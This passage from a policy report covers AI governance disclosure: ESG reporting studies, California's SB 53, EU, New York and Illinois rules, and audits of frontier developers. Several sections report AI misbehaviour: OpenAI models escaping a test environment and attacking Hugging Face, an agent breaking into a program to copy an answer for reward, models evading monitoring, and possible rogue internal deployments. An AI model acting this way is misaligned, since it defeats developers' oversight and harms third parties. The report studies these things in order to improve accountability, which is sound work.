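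Easier trading is only indirect evidence that the reports were good. An earlier version of the research, covering 25 countries with mandates up to 2017, examined the reports themselves. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure around the World* (Sautner, 2021), a summary of that version, reports that the share of companies filing ESG reports in two large databases rose by 2.9 percentage points after a mandate, compared with an average of 8.6% across the sample. Report quality did not improve on average. It improved significantly only among companies with low ESG ratings, which were also much more likely to start reporting. Companies with good ratings had often been reporting voluntarily, so the mandate changed less for them.

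The abstract of the working paper by Krüger, Sautner and colleagues (2021) states more simply that mandates increase the quality of reporting, "especially among firms with low ESG performance". A reader of the abstract alone could easily miss that the average hadn't changed. "Quality" here also meant how closely a report followed GRI's standards, and a report can do so and still be vague or untrue.

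Sautner also reported that harmful ESG incidents became rarer and less serious after disclosure became mandatory. For anyone who hopes reporting will change what companies do, this is the most important result, but it needs more support because the journal version of the paper concentrates on share trading.

### More disclosure, more disagreement

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The study used ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics for 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, all put on a scale from 0 to 100. It measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the ratings each company received in a year, which averaged 12.3 points, and compared this with a Bloomberg score, also out of 100, for how much each company disclosed.

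When a company's disclosure score rose by one standard deviation (15 points), disagreement about the company rose by 1.41 points, or about 11% of the average. The researchers compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies can't explain this. Disagreement also increased after countries made ESG reporting compulsory. This second test is weaker because much of it depends on a few countries, and because some mandates, such as Greece's, had led to little disclosure.

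When the software company Workday adopted new GRI guidelines for its 2015 report, the report grew from 54 pages to 98. Thomson Reuters then raised Workday's environmental rating, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged. All three raised its social rating.

Christensen and colleagues think raters agree more when a company discloses less because raters fill gaps in similar ways. If a company reports nothing on a subject that matters in its industry, raters tend to assume it performs badly. Once it publishes its injury rate, for example, each rater has to decide whether that rate is good. If it also publishes deaths and lost working days, raters can also choose different measures.

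Agreement among raters about a silent company therefore doesn't show that they are right. Suppose three raters give a bank zero for AI oversight because it has published nothing. The bank then discloses that its board reviewed twelve AI systems and rejected two. The raters now know much more about the bank, but they might disagree about how to score it. One might conclude that the board is willing to say no, another might worry that two bad systems got as far as the board, and a third might want to know how many systems the board never saw.

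Environmental and social disclosure accounted for most of the effect, while governance disclosure added little or nothing. The researchers attribute this to official codes, which have long described good corporate governance. That explanation is incomplete, because Berg and colleagues found that ESG agencies agreed even less about governance than about companies overall. Raters may already have disagreed so much about governance that further disclosure made little difference. In any case, AI governance has no codes as well established as those for boards and audit, so more disclosure could well increase disagreement at first. Christensen and colleagues expect the effect to weaken, and perhaps reverse, as raters come to agree on what to measure and how to interpret it.

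In a summary for the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi reported that raters disagreed less about inputs, such as whether a company has a diversity policy, than about outcomes, such as the percentage of employees who are women. They warned that this could lead raters to focus on policies because they are easier to agree on. An AI index could make the same mistake if it rewarded companies for having an AI ethics policy but ignored how many people their systems had harmed.

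*ESG Reporting Divergence* (Cheng, Lou and Yang, 2023) measures how much American companies' ESG reports differed from one another. Reports differed less among companies using the same framework, and raters disagreed more when the differences were greater. This is only an association, but it gives some reason to think that a common format could offset part of the disagreement that extra information creates.

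### How annual reports doubled in length

Required reports can also become very long. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 American companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median length rose from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The reports became more repetitive, more generic and harder to read, and they referred less often to specific people, places, dates and figures.

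To find out what had been added, the study used a statistical method that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to occur together. Three of the 150 topics explained virtually all the growth: asset valuation, internal controls over financial reporting, and risk factors. Each grew sharply when a new rule on it took effect. Changes in companies' size, complexity and exposure to lawsuits did not explain the trend.

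*The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about an earlier version of the paper, estimated that the median report for 2013 contained about 3,300 words copied exactly from elsewhere in the same report. It attributed the repetition to both companies and regulators. Lawyers may advise a company to disclose everything in case somebody sues, and the SEC and the body that sets American accounting standards sometimes ask for the same information in different places.

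The post also describes a test of whether investors learned anything from the new text. They seemed to learn something new only from the risk factors, and not from the text on internal controls. This is discouraging because internal controls are the closest of the three topics to AI governance. But investors may have had little reason to react when a company confirmed that its controls worked, and the requirement could still have led some companies to improve their controls.

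The measures of style need some caution. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study. Dyer and colleagues note that they didn't measure how useful the text was, and an experienced analyst may not mind repetition. Their finding most relevant to AI is that companies often wrote especially generic text when a requirement had little to do with them. If every listed company had to write several paragraphs about AI governance, a company with one chatbot would probably do the same. It would have less reason to write generic text if it could answer a short question with "none".

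### Scoring 11 years of climate answers

CDP, a non-profit organisation, has long sent companies a climate questionnaire on behalf of investors and large customers. The questionnaire has multiple-choice and open questions, and answers to the open ones vary in length, detail and language. *Chitchat with AI* (Hang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used language models to score companies' answers about business strategy from 2010 to 2020.

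In the first attempt, a model scored Bloomberg's answers without a rubric. When it saw all the years together, it gave the company steadily rising scores, and several other models found a similar trend. When it saw each year separately, the scores showed no trend and weren't comparable, because the model had no fixed standard to apply.

The researchers therefore had a model write a rubric for each year from that year's questions and answers. The model then merged the 11 rubrics into one, which gave up to four points for each of five items, and scored all the answers again. On the governance item, a company got one point for naming a responsible body with vague duties, two for defined oversight or a policy, and more for systematic reviews, a board mandate and executive incentives.

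To check the merged rubric, Hang and colleagues compared its ranking of companies in each year with the ranking from that year's own rubric. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.52 to 0.85. Ignoring ties, this means about 76% to 92% of company pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

That check compares the model's judgement with its own, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. The merged rubric also has flaws that a human editor should have caught. Its fifth item, on transparency, has a note to fill in a scale but no scale. Full marks for governance require a carbon price, which is an amount the company charges itself for emissions, but CDP only added questions on that subject around 2018. Earlier respondents had little reason to mention one, so part of the rise in scores over the decade probably comes from changes in the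 questions.

The fixed format still made the researchers' work far easier than using annual reports would have. Each answer was tied to a question, so they didn't have to search for the relevant passages first, which Jaworski and Sutton had to do with British reports. They could also rank each company against others that had answered in the same year, which partly corrects for changes in the form.

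Following individual companies over time was harder because only seven answered in all 11 years. Participation fell sharply in 2018, when CDP introduced a new form, and Hang and colleagues suggest the extra work as one possible reason. Revising an AI questionnaire could reduce participation in the same way.

### What can AI governance borrow?

Climate reporting has the advantage of a common unit. Companies measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. They often have to estimate their suppliers' emissions, and the estimates can be poor, but a tonne means the same thing at a bank as at a steelworks. AI governance has no such unit for the quality of a board's oversight. The table gives examples of what an AI report could and couldn't measure in this way.

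| Subject | Is there a common unit? | What a standard would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used to run AI | Yes, kilowatt-hours | Whether to include suppliers' data centres |
| Time from discovering an incident to telling the board | Yes, days | What counts as an incident, and as discovering it |
| Number of AI systems in use | Partly | What counts as one system |
| Quality of board oversight | No | Which facts to report, leaving the judgement to readers |

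The governance sections of climate reports are therefore a better guide for AI reporting than the emissions figures. Under Hang and colleagues' rubric, a company scores points for having a responsible body, a mandate and regular reviews. An evaluator could apply a similar rubric for AI to thousands of companies, but a board that approved every proposal might still get full marks.

The evidence from share trading is harder to apply to AI governance reporting. Investors can benefit from better information about a listed company even if they never read its report, because other people's trades make the share price reflect that information. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool gets no such benefit, and a developer without listed shares has no share price.

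Some lessons about sustainability reporting rules also apply to AI reporting. A government mandate without an opt-out had the largest effect on trading, and the companies that had been reporting worst improved the most. Voluntary AI reporting will probably miss the companies that report worst on AI, since they have the least reason to take part.

Europe's cutbacks show that lawmakers can scale back even compulsory reporting. Any legal force that Partnership on AI's draft has comes from existing standards, which European law now applies to far fewer companies. The retailer with 600 employees could use AI to screen every job applicant and have no duty under the ESRS to report on it.

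## What must AI companies publish by law, and in what form?

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. The EU has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect in January 2027. Outsiders get more documents as a result, but very little of the governance information is in a fixed form. These laws mostly don't cover ordinary companies that use AI. In the United States, those companies' main duties to publish information about AI come from securities law.

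### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law doesn't cover a retailer that runs a chatbot on OpenAI's model, however big the retailer is.

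Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition therefore doesn't cover a model that treats thousands of job applicants unfairly.

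The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. Five are mainly technical: following standards, setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, securing model weights, and managing risks from internal use. The other five are more relevant to evaluating governance, but the law leaves important details to the company.

| The framework must cover | The law doesn't require the company to state |
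|---|---|
| Reviewing risks and safeguards when deciding on a release or extensive internal use | Who decides, and who can refuse |
| Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Which third parties, and whether they may publish their findings |
| Governance practices that ensure the company follows its procedures | Which committee is responsible, and whether internal auditors check |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Who inside the company hears about them, and how soon |
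| Updating the framework | Which commitments changed |

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework.

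Two models' release dates and languages are easy to compare but don't help an evaluator judge governance. The summaries are much more useful, but each company chooses how long to make them. A company can also put everything in its system card, where an evaluator still has to search for it. The legislature wrote in the law that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was required, but the law provides no template, minimum level of detail or central register.

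SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for making a false statement, failing to publish a required document or breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring the case.

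The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

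### What California keeps confidential

Some of the most informative reports go only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will produce a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

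The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, even though its models had escaped their test environment. The yearly summary may leave out serious failures for the same reason.

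The law is more helpful on whistleblowing. Large developers must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. An evaluator who finds no published policy at a large developer now knows that the law requires the company to have a channel, but not whether employees trust it.

### Anthropic's second framework

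On 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, a new document called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sets out capability tiers for each. It also covers the security of model weights and Anthropic's response to incidents. Anthropic said its existing Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

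This makes it harder to know which promises are legally binding. SB 53 fines a company for breaking "its own frontier AI framework". If that means only the Compliance Framework, Anthropic could break a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy without risking this fine. The attorney general could argue that both documents count, since the law defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, but a court would have to agree. The same problem arose in May 2026, when OpenAI published a governance framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

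Anthropic wrote in December that SB 53 would ensure developers couldn't quietly abandon such commitments. They can still abandon them openly. The law lets a company weaken its framework as much as it likes, provided the framework still covers the ten subjects and the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Two months after its December statement, Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause and gave its reasons at length.

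In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from its Responsible Scaling Policy to its Compliance Framework. Anthropic's announcement of the revision didn't connect the two documents, so someone who compared only the old and new versions of the policy could easily have concluded that the company had dropped the audits.

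The Compliance Framework has a changelog, which SB 53 doesn't require. It lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In the March entry, Anthropic said it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models". A reader can't tell whether the tiers became stricter or more lenient. Comparing the versions would show this, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier ones from the site that hosted them.

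### How have companies complied so far?

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the High threshold for cyber risk, at which OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A vague commitment can therefore still protect a company after the commitment becomes legally binding.

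The best systematic evidence concerns revisions. Zhu examined eight revisions for which the developer had published some explanation, and asked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn of each material change and its direction. Of 392 material changes, the explanations mentioned 134 only in general terms and omitted 118, so such a reader would have missed or only partly understood 64% of them. Companies were less open about commitments they had weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, for which the figure was 70%, than about those they had strengthened, for which it was 52%.

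SB 53 hasn't visibly improved this. The figure was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had, and the percentages are approximate. Zhu used AI models for much of the classification, and their labels often differed from his final ones on whether an explanation was clear or only general. But the result is plausible, because the law requires a company to explain why it changed its framework, not to list what it changed.

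Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Publishing a marked-up copy would be even simpler. Anthropic does this for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but did not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

xAI is a more worrying case. It revised its framework in June 2026, and Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. The previous version contained a numerical limit, that a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new one has only a general procedure for deciding whether risks are acceptable. Zhu found no changelog, post or other statement from xAI about the revision. SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", so xAI might argue that it had nothing to justify, but that would be a hard argument to make about 44 changes.

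Legal minimums can also replace stricter promises. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European code both set a yearly minimum, but neither prevented Microsoft from keeping its six-month schedule.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has concentrated on OpenAI. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served the company with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with Californian law. He sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing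 and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports an allegation of deceptive safety claims. A state can bring a case like this under much older laws, so it isn't necessarily a test of SB 53. It could still help outsiders, because lawsuits often make internal documents public.

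### Europe has a standard form, but not for the public

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models on the European market, and further duties if a model could pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model could pose such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

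Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, while Meta refused in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way. The table lists the main documents under the Act and the Code, and who can read them.

| Document | Who can read it | Form |
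|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | The public | Fixed template |
| Model documentation, including design, training, computing power and energy use | The AI Office and national authorities on request, with parts for companies that build on the model | Fixed form in the Code |
| Safety and security framework | The AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases | Free text on set subjects |
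| Report on a model's systemic risks and safeguards | The AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases | Free text on set subjects |

The Code is better than SB 53 on governance because companies that sign its safety chapter must define who oversees, manages and monitors systemic risk, and who provides independent assurance. It would help evaluators to compare these responsibilities across companies, but signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove sensitive commercial information. The public document with the most standardised format covers training data and contains almost nothing on governance.

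The AI Office has much better access to companies' frameworks than outsiders do. According to Zhu, the Code requires signatories to review their frameworks at least every twelve months, explain how and why they changed them, and send each update to the office within five business days. The office could therefore compare every version from every signatory. If it published even a short table of the responsibilities each company has assigned, outsiders would learn more than they do from most public summaries.

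### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

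Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. A developer can therefore use the same documents in both states, which saves work but gives outsiders no new information. The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules and will share enforcement with the state's attorney general, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. The office might be able to introduce a common form without a new law, though companies could challenge its authority to do so.

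Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same template. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The biggest addition is that large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). That duty begins in 2028. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The law also has stronger rules on internal whistleblowing and bans local AI regulation (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*).

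According to another analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires a company only to describe its approach to using third parties and report the extent of their involvement with each model.

### Could Washington override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court or Congress can set one aside.

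Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

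A federal law that replaced the state laws with one compulsory form would serve outside evaluators better than the free-text disclosures made under three states' laws. If it suspended the state rules without replacing their publication duties, evaluators would again have to rely on voluntary disclosure. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### What listed companies already have to disclose

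American securities law has no separate form for AI, but several general rules can cover it. A listed company's annual report must describe the business, its main risks, and known trends likely to affect its results. Its proxy statement must describe the board's role in overseeing risk. If AI matters enough to investors, it belongs in these sections. But a bank can describe its board's oversight of risk without mentioning AI, and an outsider will rarely be able to show that the omission broke the rules. These rules also apply to frontier developers once their shares are listed.

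The SEC went further on cybersecurity. A rule it adopted in 2023 requires companies to describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cybersecurity threats, name any responsible committee and explain management's role. Companies must also label these answers so that software can read them. The answers are still free text and can be bland, but readers know where to find them.

The Investor Advisory Committee has proposed something similar for AI, but the SEC's chairman opposes special treatment for AI, so a dedicated section is unlikely soon.

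### Comparable information or just more documents?

| Law | Who reports | On what | To whom | How often | Format | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Catastrophic risk | The public; the state for incidents and internal use | Framework reviewed yearly; report with each new model | Free text on set subjects | Attorney general, if he investigates |
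| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of general-purpose models | Model details, training data, systemic risk | Mostly the AI Office | Framework reviewed yearly; documents for each model | Forms for model details and training data, otherwise free text | AI Office |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | The public and a new state office | As in California | Free text, unless the office sets a form | The office and the attorney general |
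| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | The public and the state | Much as in California, plus a yearly audit | Free text | Independent auditor from 2028; attorney general |
| US securities law | Listed companies | Whatever is material to investors | The public | Yearly, with quarterly updates | Set sections, free text | SEC staff, from time to time |

None of these laws lets an outsider compare companies' answers on who can stop a release. California's comes closest for frontier developers, because it makes ten subjects compulsory. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit, a subject each was then free to omit. A large developer would now break the law if its framework contained nothing on internal governance, but two vague sentences would probably be enough to comply.

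The EU collects more comparable information but makes little of it public. New York adds a regulator that could improve the format, and Illinois adds an auditor. American securities law produces many documents, but they contain very little comparable information about AI governance.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a reasonable case for starting this way, arguing that compulsory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But that doesn't justify leaving out questions that rarely need to change, such as which body approves a release.

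### Trade secrets, security and small firms

SB 53 lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can then at least see that something is missing and question the reason.

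A company can avoid having to justify redactions by writing less in the first place. Suppose one developer names the outside firm that tests its security but blacks out the firm's methods, while another writes only that it "works with external experts". Only the first has to justify a redaction, although it disclosed more. Requiring a minimum level of detail on each subject would remove the advantage of being vague.

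The confidential reports on internal use are another way to address security concerns. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers could publish versions of these reports with the sensitive parts removed, which would take fairly little work because the originals already exist. The paper acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, but says this is likely to be uncommon because a misleading written record could be used against the company later.

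SB 53 requires little of small firms. A start-up that fine-tunes another developer's model is covered only if the total computing power, including the original training, exceeds the threshold. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish seven basic facts about each model but does not have to publish a framework. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

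Tougher rules could still help the companies that are already ahead. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called for the law to go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. That concern would be fair if the new rules required expensive testing, but naming the committee that approves a release costs a small company no more than a large one.

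## How can an outsider tell whether a report is true?

California can fine a large developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk, but only if someone discovers that the statement is false. Suppose two banks both report that their risk committee reviews every AI system before staff start using it. One committee questions the engineers for an hour and sends some systems back, while the other approves a list of system names at the end of a meeting. An evaluator who has only the reports must give both banks the same mark.

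Narrower questions make it riskier to give a false answer, but no reporting format lets readers tell from documents alone whether a company has good practices that it describes badly or poor practices that it describes well. For that, they need evidence from someone who has seen the practices.

### When practice seems to depart from the documents

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). It had said the same in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI believed the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts,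 but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement from the published documents.

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguard in place for large-scale internal use. OpenAI published a 37-page account of the attack in August. Its investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and received a reward. OpenAI's account establishes much of what happened, but whether the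 company broke its framework may still depend on what counts as large-scale internal use.

Cases like these can't show how often companies break their promises, since outsiders hear mainly about lapses that lead to an incident or that the company admits, as Anthropic did with its late evaluations in 2024. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with a release. But the group looks for violations, so its record includes few of the promises that companies kept.

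### Where independent evidence comes from

Incidents are often the best evidence that a control has failed. Outsiders learned more about OpenAI's internal monitoring from the Hugging Face attack than from anything the company had published before it. But companies hold most incident records themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Without such a log, a company that reports no incidents may simply not have recorded them.

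Employees know how a committee works in practice, and journalists can compare what several of them say. But an employee usually sees only one part of the company and may lose their job for talking about it. Journalists also concentrate on well-known companies, so they will pick up a leak from OpenAI but are unlikely to investigate how a mid-sized insurer approves its claims software.

Government testers can examine a model before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British and American AI institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Such tests provide good evidence about the model but little about the board. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts to examine companies on a large scale.

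Legal action can uncover information that companies would not volunteer. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack in August, Axios reported, and California's followed with a subpoena and then a lawsuit. Testimony in *Musk v. Altman* revealed that OpenAI's safety committee had requested two delays. But lawsuits are slow, and cases over false claims, such as those the SEC has brought over misleading statements about AI, require a company to have said something specific enough to be false.

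### An outside evaluator goes inside

An independent assessor with access to internal records can test a company's report without waiting for something to go wrong. METR has come closest to doing this at frontier developers. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

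The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could remove private information about themselves, and each could withdraw without explanation at any time before approving the use of its information. METR also acknowledged that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which an index maker would have wanted.

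METR has also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that dealt with AI systems automating research. Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions depended on this evidence. Readers can't see the evidence themselves, but they know that someone outside Anthropic has seen it.

### What would a full audit examine?

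Work like METR's is unusual. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of frontier AI as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Developers and evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers often updated a system without having anyone reassess it. Most assessments measured what a model could do or, increasingly, whether it tended to deceive, and few looked at risk governance or safety culture. A system card that mentions outside testers is therefore weak evidence about who makes decisions at the company.

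The researchers propose frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts use private information to verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would examine the developer's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance, including who makes decisions, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff cut corners. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

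Auditors would examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can still give a wrong picture of the company. A chatbot may have excellent safeguards while an internal version of the same model has broader permissions and weaker monitoring. An audit of ChatGPT alone could have missed the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which began in internal testing.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, or how confident auditors can be in their conclusions. At level 1, auditors query the model through an interface, see limited private information and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see some of the model's internal workings and records of computing power, and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. At level 3, they have full access to the models and may examine any process. At level 4, they assume the company may be trying to cheat, so they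 also check the hardware and use logs that reveal tampering. The table applies the levels to one claim, that a named committee approves every release. The costs are the researchers' estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | How auditors could check the claim | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Read documents the company provides and interview key staff | Gaps between the documents and actual practice |
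| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Read release checklists and decision records, and interview staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Follow major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Send several independent teams and inspect without warning | Entirely new methods of evasion |

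Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 1 is not enough for questions about governance, because its auditors can notice contradictions between a policy and a company's other documents but can't reliably tell whether staff follow the policy. Level 2 is the lowest level at which an outsider could learn whether the committee met. In January 2026 the researchers expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

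Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations, including METR, that evaluate AI or certify products and would probably get more work if developers adopted the paper's proposal. This is a reason to be more careful with its case for auditing than with its account of what each level would miss, because that account makes audits harder to oversell.

### Audit cards

Readers of an audit report also need to know how far to trust it. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues propose that every evaluation report justify its methods, state its assumptions and limits, and cover six subjects. They derived the six subjects from 25 earlier papers and interviewed ten experts. They then scored 20 reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outside evaluators, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive).

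The table gives the average scores. Its last column shows what such a card might contain for the investigation that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out for METR into the Hugging Face attack. The details about payment and transcripts come from noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

| Subject | What the card should state | Average score | The Hugging Face investigation |
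|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 | Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research |
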